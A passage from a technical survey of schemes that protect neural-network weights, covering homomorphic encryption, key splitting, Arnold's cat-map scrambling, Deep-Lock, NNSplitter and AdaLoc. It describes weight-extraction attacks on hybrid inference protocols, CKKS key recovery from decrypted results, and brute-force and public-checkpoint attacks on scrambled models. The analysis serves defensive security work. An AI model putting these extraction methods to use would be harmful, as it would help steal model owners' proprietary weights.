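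| CryptoNets in HeLayers | 1 | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 1.2 |
| CryptoNets in HeLayers | 8,192 | 13.52 s | 41.32 s | 3.1 |
| AlexNet in HeLayers | 1 | 181.9 s | 358.1 s | 2.0 |

The ratio evidently depends a lot on how the program packs numbers into slots. For AlexNet, memory use rose from 123.8 to 223.4 GB, close to the expected doubling. AlexNet's accuracy also fell from 86.1% to 80.6%, because ReLU and other steps had to be replaced with functions that FHE can compute. Plain weights require the same replacements, so encrypting the weights did not cause the loss.

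These networks are a poor guide to language models because none of them needed bootstrapping, which takes the same amount of computation whether or not the weights are encrypted. Encrypting a language model's weights would also make the memory problem worse. A server can encode plain weights as it needs them, but it has to store encrypted weights as finished ciphertexts, which take up about twice as much space as Cachemir's encoded weights.

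Packing also makes pruning less effective. Pruning is a common way to speed up networks by setting unimportant weights to zero and skipping them, but the server can skip a ciphertext only if all its slots are zero. *HE-PEx* (Aharoni, Baruch and colleagues, 2022) pruned 85% of a network's weights, and only 17% of the ciphertexts became empty. Reordering the neurons so that the zeros fell into the same ciphertexts cut running time and memory by about 60% on a small network that compresses and rebuilds images. However, if the owner leaves out the empty ciphertexts, the server can see which ones are missing.

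Few systems encrypt the weights. Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023) present *HE-MAN*, a toolset for running standard model files under FHE. They mention that an encrypted model on a cloud server would run more slowly, but they measured only unencrypted weights. In *FHEON*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025) describe unencrypted weights on the server as typical and encrypted weights as a possible extension.

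### Who holds the key

HE-PEx (Aharoni et al.) describes three arrangements. In one, the owner and the users belong to the same organisation, such as a hospital that runs its own model on a rented server, so they can share the key and need to keep out only the cloud company.

If only the owner holds the decryption key, users encrypt their inputs with the owner's public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. The owner decrypts each result and sends it to the user. The owner could read the inputs too if the cloud company handed them over, so users must trust the two companies not to collude.

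If the user alone holds the key, the owner encrypts the model with the user's public key before uploading it. The answers are now private, but the owner has to trust the user and the cloud company not to collude. The reason lies in what decryption does. Write pk for the public key and sk for the secret key. To multiply weights w by inputs x, the server needs both under the same key, and the answer y comes out under that key too:

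$$c_w = \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(w),\quad c_x = \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(x),\quad c_y = \mathrm{Eval}(c_w, c_x)$$

$$\mathrm{Dec}_{sk}(c_y) = y \qquad\text{and equally}\qquad \mathrm{Dec}_{sk}(c_w) = w$$

The key that decrypts the answers also decrypts any other ciphertext made for it, including the weights. In the toy example, a user who gets hold of the encrypted weight (200, 619) computes 200 · 7 + 619 = 2,019, which leaves 19, or 1.9, close to the true weight of 2. A user could therefore get the whole model from a dishonest employee at the cloud company or a stolen backup.

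When users hold the keys, each customer also needs a separate encrypted copy of the model, as Jain and colleagues point out. AlexNet is tiny by 2026 standards, but Aharoni and colleagues estimated in HeLayers that encrypting it takes 25 to 28 minutes on one processor thread, and the measured times were somewhat longer.

For the same reason, a company can't protect its weights by selling customers an encrypted model to run by themselves. The key they need to read the answers would also let them read the weights. Gomez, Wilhelm and colleagues (2019), in *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a compromise for the software company SAP. An encrypted model runs on a device in the field, and the device sends each encrypted answer to a separate "decryption agent" that holds the key. On a small Nvidia computer, classifying one image took 89.1 milliseconds without encryption and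 from 2.1 seconds to an hour and 33 minutes with it, depending on the configuration.

The agent has to decrypt only genuine answers, but it can't easily tell which ones are genuine. If it returns its results to the customer, a dishonest customer could submit (200, 619) as though it were an answer. Checking the result against the known weights wouldn't help, because the customer can first add 300 to the second half of the pair, so that the agent decrypts 31.9, and then subtract 30 to recover the weight. The same trick works against an owner who holds the key and decrypts answers for users, if a user and the server work together.

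### Splitting the key

Threshold encryption divides the secret key so that decryption requires several parties. In the toy example, the owner could hold 3 and the user 4, which add up to s = 7. To decrypt (123, 180), the owner computes 123 · 3 = 369 and the user computes 123 · 4 = 492. Adding these to the 180 from the ciphertext gives 1,041, which leaves 41, or 4.1, as before. Each party must add a little noise to its contribution, because otherwise anyone who saw the owner's 369 could divide it by 123 to recover the owner's share of the key.

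Multi-key encryption lets each party create its own key independently. The server can combine ciphertexts made under different keys, and decrypting the result requires all of those keys. The owner can therefore encrypt the model once for all customers. In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, Chen, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer network to classify a digit in about 1.8 seconds, with the digit and the model encrypted under different keys. Ciphertexts grow with the number of keys, but a model owner and one customer need only two.

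Unlike a user-held key, both methods stop a user from decrypting stolen weights alone. But the owner has to help decrypt every answer, which puts them in the same position as SAP's decryption agent. A user and a server who collude can disguise a weight as an answer and ask the owner to help decrypt it. To prevent this, the server would have to prove that each ciphertext came from running the network, which adds another computationally demanding layer of cryptography. The owner must also stay online, although helping to decrypt an answer takes far less computing than running the model.

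### Traces in the noise

An encrypted answer can reveal more to the client than the answer it contains, even when the server is honest and the weights never leave it. This matters most when, as in the previous section, the server uses unencrypted weights and the client holds the key.

Take the top row of W, (2, −1), and the input (4, 1), for which the right answer is 7. The client encrypts the two inputs with errors of its own choosing, say 1 and −2, so they decrypt to 41 and 8 instead of 40 and 10. The server multiplies by the encoded weights 20 and −10 and adds. The client decrypts the result and gets

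$$20\cdot 41 - 10\cdot 8 = 740$$

If the client knows that the answer must be a whole number, it rounds 7.4 to 7. The remaining 40 is noise, but the server's weights have shaped it: it equals 20 · 1 + (−10) · (−2). Dividing by 10 gives a second equation from a single query:

$$4w_1 + w_2 = 7,\qquad w_1 - 2w_2 = 4$$

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The answer alone would have left infinitely many possible pairs of weights. The other half of the ciphertext also leaks information, because the server multiplied the client's known random numbers by the same weights.

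An encryption scheme has circuit privacy, also called function privacy, if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the server's calculation beyond the answer, even to someone who holds the secret key. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) requires this property of the encryption it uses. To achieve it, the server first adds a fresh encryption of zero, which replaces the random numbers that could reveal its calculation with new ones. It then hides the old noise under much larger noise, a method called noise flooding.

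How much larger follows from a short calculation. Suppose the weight-dependent noise lies between −B and B, and the server adds a random number drawn evenly from −F to F. Two different sets of weights can shift the total by at most 2B, so the two ranges of possible totals overlap except for a share of about

$$\frac{2B}{2F} = \frac{B}{F}$$

at each end. Only a total in that small share helps the client tell the two sets apart. Setting F = 2⁴⁰B reduces the chance to about one in a trillion per query. With the toy's noise of 40, F would have to be about 44 trillion, so the modulus would need roughly 40 more bits to leave room for the answer. Those bits come out of the budget for multiplications. The calculation also assumes an honest client. A client that encrypts its input with abnormally large errors makes B larger than the server has allowed for.

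The encryption settings can also reveal something about the model, because the client needs them to generate its keys. In the version of HE-MAN that uses CKKS, the length of the modulus depends on the model. Nocker and colleagues acknowledge that a client can use this length to work out the maximum number of successive multiplications and the largest range of intermediate values. Their CryptoNets model had a 218-bit modulus for seven multiplications, and LeNet-5, a deeper digit classifier, had 437 bits for 15, so a client could easily tell them apart. An owner can avoid this by using the same generous settings for every model, but this slows calculation for the smaller ones.

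Similarly, encrypting the weights leaves the full architecture visible to the server, because the server has to know which operations to perform. As the first section explained, the architecture is a weak secret anyway.

### Clients who change the numbers between layers

Much of the work on private inference uses a hybrid protocol, in which client and server share the calculation. Homomorphic encryption handles the matrix multiplications, and a different method handles steps such as ReLU that are awkward for FHE. Hybrids can be much faster. Nocker and colleagues cite Cheetah, a hybrid that ran ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, in 80.3 seconds, although client and server had to exchange 2.3 GB of data for one image.

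After each matrix multiplication, the server holds an encrypted intermediate value y. It subtracts a random mask r and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it to get y − r, which looks random. The client and server then compute ReLU(y) together, often with a garbled circuit, which evaluates a function bit by bit without revealing either party's input to the other. Each party again gets a random-looking share of the output. The client encrypts its share and sends it back, and the next layer begins.

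These protocols are secure against an honest-but-curious client, but a dishonest one can enter y − r + 5 instead of y − r. The calculation then continues as if the intermediate value had been y + 5. The server doesn't detect the change because it sees only random-looking numbers. The client can therefore change values inside every layer, while an ordinary user can change only the network's input.

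*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses this weakness to recover the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best extraction attack on an ordinary prediction service. The client shifts the intermediate values so that the network behaves like a system of linear equations, then solves those equations for the weights. The attack needs the network's numerical score for each class.

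Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, showed how a client can recover the weights from class labels alone. The client first finds an input for which two classes are exactly tied, so that any small change decides between them. Suppose a hidden value is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. If the client adds 2, ReLU still gives 0 and the tie remains. If it adds 3.1, ReLU gives 0.1 and the tie will almost certainly break. By finding how much it must add before the tie breaks, the client learns that the hidden value was −3. It can also set the values entering a layer to zero, or all but one of them to zero, so that the hidden values reveal individual weights. The attack works on each layer separately, however deep the network is.

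Chen and Fan compare the number of queries with those of earlier attacks that recover an equivalent network through an ordinary prediction service.

| Attack | Output the client sees | Deepest network | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service, 2020 | Scores | 2 layers | About 10 |
| Ordinary service, 2020 | Scores | 4 layers | About 200 |
| Muse, hybrid protocol | Scores | 10 layers | 1 divided by the number of classes |
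| SEEK, hybrid protocol | Labels only | No limit | About 50 |

For a network with ten classes and 100,000 weights, the figure for Muse would mean about 10,000 queries. SEEK needs more queries per weight. In a test on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights, it used an average of 45.8, so a complete copy would take more than 500 million queries. A provider that limits or charges for queries could easily notice. The recovered weights had an average relative error of less than 0.005%. Training a substitute on the model's answers takes less than one query per weight, but it copies only the model's behaviour, and less exactly.

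### What it costs to keep clients honest

The usual defence attaches a tag to every intermediate value. The server chooses a secret number α and gives each value x the tag αx. Both x and its tag are split into shares. A client that wants to raise x by 5 would also have to raise the tag by 5α, but it doesn't know α. If the tag no longer matches the value, the server stops before the client learns anything useful.

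Lehmkuhl and colleagues built such a protocol, also called Muse. It answers a query 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than a similar protocol without the protection and sends 1.4 times as much data. These figures exclude most of the extra work, which the two parties do before the query arrives. By Xu and colleagues' count, which includes that work, Muse needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, a hybrid that assumes an honest-but-curious client.

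*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced this considerably by producing the tags more efficiently inside the garbled circuits. According to its *Artifact Appendix*, SIMC needs 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times faster. SIMC 2.0 is another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster on several standard image classifiers.

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaced the garbled circuits with a lighter method, cutting communication by up to 94% and running time by up to 43% compared with SIMC. It also found that SIMC could leak intermediate values if a developer combined it with certain later improvements to garbled circuits, especially reusable ones. Such a leak matters because a client who knows a layer's inputs and outputs can find its weights by linear regression. The finding doesn't break SIMC as published.

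An owner can also avoid the problem by giving the client no intermediate results to alter. *XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) puts a whole network into garbled circuits, so the number of exchanges doesn't grow with the number of layers. To make this practical, it uses networks trained with weights that are all +1 or −1. The FHE systems for Llama in the previous section also run every layer on the server. The main reason to prefer a hybrid is speed, and the tags reduce that advantage.

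### When a decrypted answer reveals the key

CKKS has a further weakness when someone shares a decrypted result. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that an attacker who sees a ciphertext and its full-precision decryption can often compute the secret key.

The toy cipher shows why. The ciphertext (123, 180) decrypts to 41, or 4.1. Someone who sees both knows that

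$$123\,s + 180 \equiv 41 \pmod{1000}$$

and this equation has only one solution, s = 7. CKKS leaves the error in the answer, so publishing 4.1 gives away the error that should have hidden s. A scheme that rounds the result to exactly 4 keeps the error hidden. In real CKKS, one ciphertext amounts to thousands of equations at once, so a single answer can be enough. Li and Micciancio recovered complete keys from the open-source libraries HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE in modest running times.

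A user who keeps the answers private isn't exposed to this attack. An owner who encrypts the weights, holds the key and sends decrypted answers to customers is much more exposed. The cloud company already has every ciphertext, so it could open an account, submit one query and receive the decrypted answer. From the ciphertexts and that answer, it could compute the owner's key and decrypt the entire model. It wouldn't have to break the protocol, so the honest-but-curious assumption doesn't rule this out.

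The developers of the main libraries responded with another form of noise flooding, in which the key holder adds random noise to the decrypted result before sharing it. This hides the original error but reduces precision somewhat. Li, Micciancio, Schultz and colleagues (2022) proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* that this works if the noise is large enough to hide the worst error the calculation could produce. They also proved that far less noise would not be enough.

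That worst case is often far above the typical error, so developers have been tempted to add less noise. Guo, Nabokov, Suvanto and colleagues showed in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) that attackers can still recover keys when the amount of noise is based on the average error.

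## Chaotic Weights: scrambling a network with Arnold's cat map

Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for a model that has to run on a customer's own device. It takes less computation to store the weights in the wrong order and restore the right order only when the processor needs them. *Chaotic Weights* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this with Arnold's cat map, a formula from the mathematics of chaos. Scrambling doesn't change the weights' values, so a customer who buys the key gets the original accuracy.

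Lin and colleagues estimated that a thief would need about 21 million years to find the key by trial and error. But their fast version has so few possible keys that, if the owner scrambles one layer, a search at the same speed would take about two months.

### How the cat map moves weights

A convolutional layer takes in C channels, which are grids of numbers such as the red, green and blue parts of a picture, and produces N new ones. It has a small square of weights, often three by three, called a kernel, for each pair of input and output channels. The layer's weights therefore form a C by N table of kernels. A fully connected layer's weights form the same kind of table, with a single weight in each cell.

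Chaotic Weights takes an S by S block of this table and moves the kernel in row x and column y to a new position:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{\tau} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} \pmod S$$

The number τ is how many times to repeat the step. This formula is Arnold's cat map, named after the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who demonstrated its mixing effect on a picture of a cat.

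Take S = 4 and τ = 1, and count rows and columns from zero. The kernel at (0, 2) moves to (0 + 2, 0 + 2·2) = (2, 4), which is (2, 0) after taking remainders. The whole block changes like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A&B&C&D\\ E&F&G&H\\ I&J&K&L\\ M&N&O&P \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} A&N&K&H\\ L&E&B&O\\ C&P&I&F\\ J&G&D&M \end{pmatrix}$$

A second step takes C from (2, 0) to (2, 2), and a third takes it back to (0, 2). After three steps all 16 kernels are back in their original positions, because the cube of the matrix has the entries 5, 8, 8 and 13, which leave remainders of 1, 0, 0 and 1 when divided by 4.

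The scrambling breaks the network because each kernel now connects the wrong pair of channels. The map also scatters each row over the whole block. This matters because reordering a layer's channels would give little protection, as the network works just as well if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on a different scheme that recovers weights only up to such a reordering and still yields a working copy.

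The numbers 5, 8 and 13 are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, and the pattern holds for every τ:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{\tau} = \begin{pmatrix} F_{2\tau-1} & F_{2\tau} \\ F_{2\tau} & F_{2\tau+1} \end{pmatrix}$$

A program can therefore compute the result of any number of steps directly. To unscramble, it applies the inverse matrix. For τ = 1, the inverse has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) and sends (2, 0) back to (0, 2). Lin and colleagues print the inverse with its diagonal entries swapped, presumably a misprint, since they report that unscrambling restores the original accuracy.

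The key lists the scrambled layers, with a τ and an S for each. The matrix of a more general cat map has two more adjustable numbers, p and q. Lin and colleagues set both to 1 for speed, so neither is part of the key.

When the network runs, the program unscrambles each protected layer just before using it and scrambles it again afterwards. The complete model is never unscrambled in memory all at once, though an attacker could copy one layer at a time. Lin and colleagues suggest preventing this by unscrambling the weights on the chip and never writing them back to main memory. They ran their tests on an ordinary processor and graphics card, so they did not demonstrate this defense.

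### Accuracy without the key

The main tests used networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. One of them, ResNet-18, is right 69.76% of the time. When Lin and colleagues scrambled all of a late layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, accuracy fell to 0.196%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Scrambling only a 256 by 256 block, a quarter of that layer, left accuracy at 61.494%.

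The block has to be square, so it can't cover all of a layer with unequal numbers of input and output channels. The first layer of another classifier, VGG-16, has three input channels and 64 output channels. Scrambling the largest possible block there, three by three, lowered accuracy by only 1.23 percentage points.

To choose a key, the owner picks the layers and τ at random and tries different values of S. They measure the scrambled network's accuracy on some test images, reject any S that lowers accuracy by less than 20 points, and keep the remaining value whose scrambling is quickest to undo. Smaller blocks are quicker to unscramble, so this procedure favours the weakest scrambling that passes the test. ResNet-18 counts as protected at any accuracy below 49.76%, so a thief could still have a model that is right almost half the time.

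The damage to an image-segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene, also varied a lot between keys. With one key, the network's score for matching the correct regions fell by 33.53 points to 40.96%, but it missed only a distant car in the example shown. With another key, the score was 4.48% and the network found no cars.

Scrambling more layers protects the network better. With one set of keys, the accuracy of the classifier GoogLeNet fell from 69.78% to 38.27% with one scrambled layer, 4.76% with two and 0.58% with three. Scrambling the second and third layers slowed the network by less than two images per second in total.

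The delay depends mainly on block size. VGG-16 classified 211.86 images per second without protection, 208.33 with a fast key and 104.17 with the slowest key shown, which added 4.88 milliseconds per image. Lin and colleagues found that unscrambling a 384-wide block on a server processor also took 4.88 milliseconds.

### Two months instead of 21 million years

The estimate of 21 million years is for VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers with an average of 305 channels. Lin and colleagues multiply

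$$2^{13}\times 305^2\times 305^2\times 10 \approx 7\times 10^{14}$$

and allow one second to test each key. The first factor counts the ways of choosing which layers to scramble, and the last allows ten values of τ. The factors in the middle would make sense if the owner could scramble any rectangle in a layer, because a rectangle has two row limits and two column limits. But the key contains only the width S, which has about 305 possible values, while 305⁴ is more than eight billion.

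The number of useful values of τ is also limited, because repeating the map eventually restores the original order. Freeman Dyson and Harold Falk studied the number of steps this takes, called the period, in a 1992 paper. Nance (2011) explains in *Periods of the discretized Arnold's Cat Mapping and its extension to n-dimensions* that the period is the smallest t for which the Fibonacci number F₂ₜ is divisible by the block width S and F₂ₜ₋₁ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by S. For a 48-wide block, the period is 12, since F₂₄ = 46,368 is 966 · 48 and F₂₃ = 28,657 is 597 · 48 + 1.

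Dyson and Falk proved that the period is at most 3S. *A review of cryptosystems based on multi layer chaotic mappings* (Bhowmik et al., 2022) gives the full theorem. The period equals 3S only when S is twice a power of five, such as 10, 50 or 250, and is at most 12S/7 for most other widths. The formulas in *The Graph Structure of the Generalized Discrete Arnold's Cat Map* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2017) imply that the period is exactly 3S/4 when S is a power of two and at least 4.

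| Width of the block, S | Steps until the order returns |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 48 | 12 |
| 124 | 15 |
| 384 | 96 |
| 512 | 384 |

One of the fast VGG-16 keys scrambles a 48-wide block with τ = 5. An attacker who knew the layer and the width would have only 11 values of τ to try.

Setting τ = 384 leaves a 512-wide block unchanged, and some other values leave many kernels in place, because some positions return to their starting point after fewer iterations than others. In a 16-wide block, Li and colleagues found 16 cycles of 12 positions, ten of six, one of three and a single position that never moves. With τ = 6, only the positions in the 12-position cycles change, so 64 of the 256 kernels end up where they began. Lin and colleagues concluded that an owner can pick τ freely, but they tested only five values between 1 and 156, all of which worked.

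These bounds allow a new estimate of the search, which is a simple calculation and not a published attack. Suppose the owner has scrambled one layer and its block is at most 512 wide. Allowing 3S values of τ for each width S gives

$$\sum_{S=1}^{512} 3S = 3\cdot\frac{512\cdot 513}{2} = 393{,}984$$

possible settings. If the attacker doesn't know which of 13 layers it is, there are about 5.1 million. At one second per trial, that takes 59 days. The true number is lower, because several of VGG-16's layers are narrower than 512 and most periods are well below 3S.

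An attacker could test a key in about one second on the graphics card that Lin and colleagues used. The card runs VGG-16 on about 200 images per second, and 200 images are plenty to tell an accuracy of 70% from one of 1%. Ten such cards would finish the search in under a week. Lin and colleagues assumed that testing a key in one second would take a supercomputer, because running all 50,000 test images took about 20 minutes on their card.

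Scrambling several layers makes a blind search much longer, because the possibilities multiply. With two scrambled layers out of 13, there are 78 possible pairs and about 1.2 × 10¹³ settings, which would take some 380,000 years to try at one second each. This estimate assumes that the attacker can't test the layers separately, but the GoogLeNet results suggest that an attacker could. If each smaller set of scrambled layers in those results is part of the next larger one, restoring one layer of three would raise accuracy from 0.58% to 4.76%, and restoring a second would raise it to 38.27%. An attacker with a few hundred labelled images could detect these increases and confirm each correct guess, so the search times for the layers would add up instead of multiplying.

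An owner could put p and q back into the key, but every version of the map is equivalent to a two-by-two matrix of integers modulo S with determinant 1, and for S = 512 there are only about 100 million such matrices. At one second each, trying them all on one layer of known width would take about three years on one machine, and much less if the work were split across many.

Such overestimates are not unusual in this field. *Towards accurate keyspace analysis of chaos-based image ciphers* examines several ciphers whose designers had claimed very large numbers of keys, and points out that a long key may produce fewer different scramblings than its length suggests.

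### What a public checkpoint gives away

Lin and colleagues mention two faster attacks on the cat map but argue that neither applies, because a thief has only the scrambled weights and the architecture. A known-plaintext attack requires some of the original data along with its scrambled version. A chosen-plaintext attack also requires a way to have data of the attacker's choice scrambled.

A known-plaintext attack would need very little data, because the map is linear. In the four-by-four example, the kernel at (1, 0) moves to (1, 1) and the kernel at (0, 1) moves to (1, 2). These two new positions are the columns of the matrix, so anyone who recognises those two kernels can work out where all the others went, even if p and q are secret.

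Public checkpoints can supply the original weights. Lin and colleagues took their test networks from open collections of trained models, so anyone could download the unscrambled versions. A real owner would protect private weights, but if those were fine-tuned from a public model, they would differ only slightly from the public weights before scrambling. Scrambling puts an unrelated kernel in almost every position, so a thief could subtract the public weights from the stolen ones and look for large differences, which would show which layers the owner scrambled and where each block ends. The thief could then try each τ and keep the one that brings the block closest to the public version, without running the network.

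Nobody appears to have published this attack on Chaotic Weights, and it would fail if the owner had trained the network from scratch. Attacks on other schemes that reorder weights, discussed below with ArrowCloak, use similar comparisons.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the thief has no training data. They argue that someone with the data, the architecture and enough computing power could train their own model and wouldn't need to steal one. That is true of someone with all the data, but a thief with only a small share of it has a good reason to steal. A key that scrambles one layer of VGG-16 leaves the other 12 convolutional layers intact, so the thief might need to retrain only one. Lin and colleagues did not test this attack. Their brute-force estimate assumes that the attacker measures accuracy after each guess, which normally requires labelled examples that the thief could also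 use for retraining.

### Encrypting every value

Other schemes change the weights' values instead of their positions. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt every weight in the network. They combine the bits of each weight wᵢ with a key kᵢ using XOR, which flips a bit wherever the key has a 1. They then pass the result through an S-box, a fixed public table that replaces each byte with another:

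$$w_i' = \mathrm{Sbox}[\,w_i \oplus k_i\,]$$

They use the S-box from AES, the standard cipher for stored and transmitted data, and derive the kᵢ from one master key with AES's key schedule. For example, a computer stores a weight of 0.5 as the four bytes 3F 00 00 00. If the key bytes are 6C 53 01 10, XOR gives 53 53 01 10, and the S-box turns this into ED ED 7C CA. Read as a number, these bytes are about −9.2 × 10²⁷.

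Alam and Mukhopadhyay tried 100 random wrong keys on each of three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million weights, and average accuracy was no better than guessing. Retraining the locked models on 10% of the training data didn't help, although the same share restored much of the accuracy of networks protected by HPNN, an earlier hardware lock. This is a good result because a thief would do better to start from random weights than from the encrypted ones.

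The weak point is the key schedule. The S-box is public, so anyone can reverse it to recover wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ, and security then depends on the kᵢ being unpredictable. AES's key schedule normally stretches a 16-byte key to 176 bytes, enough for 44 four-byte weights. Alam and Mukhopadhyay don't explain how they stretch it to cover 1.25 million weights. If the same 176 bytes simply repeated, an attacker could work out parts of them by counting, because most trained weights are small numbers whose first byte takes only a few values. The schedule is also reversible, so an attacker who knows four neighbouring weights can recover 16 consecutive bytes of its output and compute the master key from them.

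### Hiding a few decisive weights

Some designers change as few weights as possible, so that the secret is small enough to fit in protected memory. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues) lowered accuracy by 81 to 88 points on three image tasks by changing as little as 0.000205% of a network's weights. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to chance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by changing 275 of the network's more than 11 million weights.

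NNSplitter uses a learning algorithm to find the filters (sets of kernels) that matter most. Within them, it changes only weights that lie very close to a constant c. Because their original values are nearly the same, the secret consists of only a list of their positions and c. The new values stay within the network's normal range, because a thief could easily spot and remove extreme ones.

The secret goes into the device's trusted execution environment, where applications may have only about 10 MB of memory. Most of the calculation runs outside it on the altered weights. The trusted environment then corrects the outputs of the affected channels, so the original weights never have to return to ordinary memory. Chaotic Weights has no such arrangement. Attackers have found ways to undo sparse changes like these too, which are also covered under ArrowCloak.

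Retraining is a more basic problem, because nearly all the weights still hold what the network learned. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) locked ResNet-152, a large image classifier that had learned to read handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on three other image datasets and measured its accuracy without the key. In the table, CoreLocker is a 2024 scheme that disables influential channels, and AdaLoc is Wang, Ma and colleagues' own scheme.

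| Lock | Fashion-MNIST, no key | CIFAR-10, no key | CIFAR-100, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

With the key, accuracy was between 87% and 94% in every case. Fine-tuning had therefore nearly removed the first two locks and badly weakened the third. An owner who updates a locked model for a new customer may unlock it by accident. But the test doesn't show how much a thief gains, because a thief with all that training data could have started from a public model.

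AdaLoc sets the most influential 5% of the filters or neurons to zero and keeps their original values as the key. Owners update only those values, so removing them still disables the updated model. An attacker can see from the zeros exactly where the missing weights belong, but Wang and colleagues accept this and keep only the values secret. The key is much larger than NNSplitter's. For ResNet-152, which has about 60 million weights, 5% comes to roughly 12 MB at four bytes per weight, or 6 MB at two.

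Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that removing the key makes the network useless, but their argument is weak for shallow networks. They show that the variance of the outputs is multiplied by at most 0.95 at each layer, so after 13 layers it may only have halved. Making all the outputs smaller doesn't change which class gets the highest score. The experiments are better evidence. With the key removed, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.4% to 1.2%.

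Wang and colleagues' test against a thief is less convincing. An attacker who retrained the locked network with up to 20% of the training data reached at most 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training pictures of clothing. A very simple classifier trained from scratch on 12,000 of those pictures would ordinarily score above 80%. Either the locked weights are a bad starting point or the retraining was poorly tuned, and a thief would quickly try something else. Wang and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues' estimate to suggest that cracking a network might take a supercomputer millions of years. That estimate came from counting cat-map keys, so it doesn't apply to AdaLoc, whose secret is a list of missing values.

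### More chaos, and what AES already does

*Active Protection Scheme of DNN Intellectual Property Rights* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) elaborates on Chaotic Weights by replacing the cat map with a "hyper-chaotic" system, a set of four equations whose solutions diverge rapidly when their starting values differ slightly. The scheme solves the equations step by step and sorts the resulting numbers to get a new order for the weights. If the numbers were 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the second weight would come first, then the fourth, the first and the third. The scheme also adds a small change to each selected weight. It can cover regions of any shape and, unlike the cat map, doesn't repeat after a few steps.

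Duan and colleagues encrypted 1% of the weights in each of 80% of the layers, which reduced seven image classifiers to roughly chance accuracy. Fine-tuning with a small amount of data raised accuracy to at most 28.24% on CIFAR-10. In a stronger attack with 60% of the data, one network recovered to 57.62%, compared with 96.26% originally. They didn't compare these figures with networks trained on the same data from random weights or a public checkpoint, so it's unclear whether the stolen weights helped or hindered the attacker.

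The four starting values have about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, equivalent to a 47-bit key. A thousand machines, each testing a million combinations per second, would try them all in about 28 hours. The full key also contains the position and the change for every encrypted weight, which makes it harder to guess but much longer. Both sides must also solve the chaotic equations with exactly the same rounding, or they may get different orders.

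To protect the starting values, Duan and colleagues encrypt them with AES-256, and they send the key over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. But an owner who has AES available could use it on the weights directly. In a common mode of operation, the owner numbers the blocks of data and encrypts each one as

$$c_i = w_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(i)$$

where wᵢ is now a block of 16 bytes, or four weights. AES turns the number i into 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key K, and a second XOR with the same bytes restores the weights. Deep-Lock has a similar structure but replaces the ten or more rounds of AES with one substitution. With a 128-bit key, AES has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Knowing some of the weights doesn't help an attacker find the others, so a public checkpoint reveals only what it already contains. And because one key covers the whole file, the attacker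 can't solve one layer at a time.

Judging by the published figures, AES would probably have been faster than chaotic scrambling, even though speed is the usual argument for scrambling. Lin and colleagues needed 4.88 milliseconds to unscramble a 384-wide block of three-by-three kernels, which takes up 5.3 MB at four bytes per weight. That is about 1.1 gigabytes per second. Server processors of that generation have built-in AES instructions that typically handle several gigabytes per second on one core.

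Image encryption researchers have had the same argument for years. *When an attacker meets a cipher-image in 2018* (2019) reviews a study that found chaos-based ciphers no faster or more secure than AES, though it treats that finding as open to debate. The study also ran the field's popular statistical tests on four deliberately insecure ciphers, and concluded from the results that the tests are no guide to security. This matters for scrambled networks because Lin and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both offer an unchanged distribution of weights as evidence of protection. An unchanged distribution may hide that someone has altered the file, but it doesn't make the original order hard to find.

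Lin and colleagues' other precautions would work equally well with AES. A chip could decrypt one layer at a time, keep the plain weights in its internal memory and erase them after use. The key would have to be stored or generated where the customer can't read it, and Lin and colleagues suggest secure memory or a key derived from the chip's manufacturing variations. Any device with that hardware could also run AES.

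Unlike an AES-encrypted file, a scrambled file still runs as a neural network, so an owner might give away a mildly scrambled model as a trial version. NNSplitter makes better use of this property, because an ordinary processor can do most of the computation with the altered weights while a small protected part corrects the results. With AES, the chip that does the multiplication has to hold the plain weights, and memory for a whole model is much harder to protect than the memory NNSplitter needs for 275 positions and one number.

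## Hardware Protected Neural Network: sign flips controlled by a key on the chip

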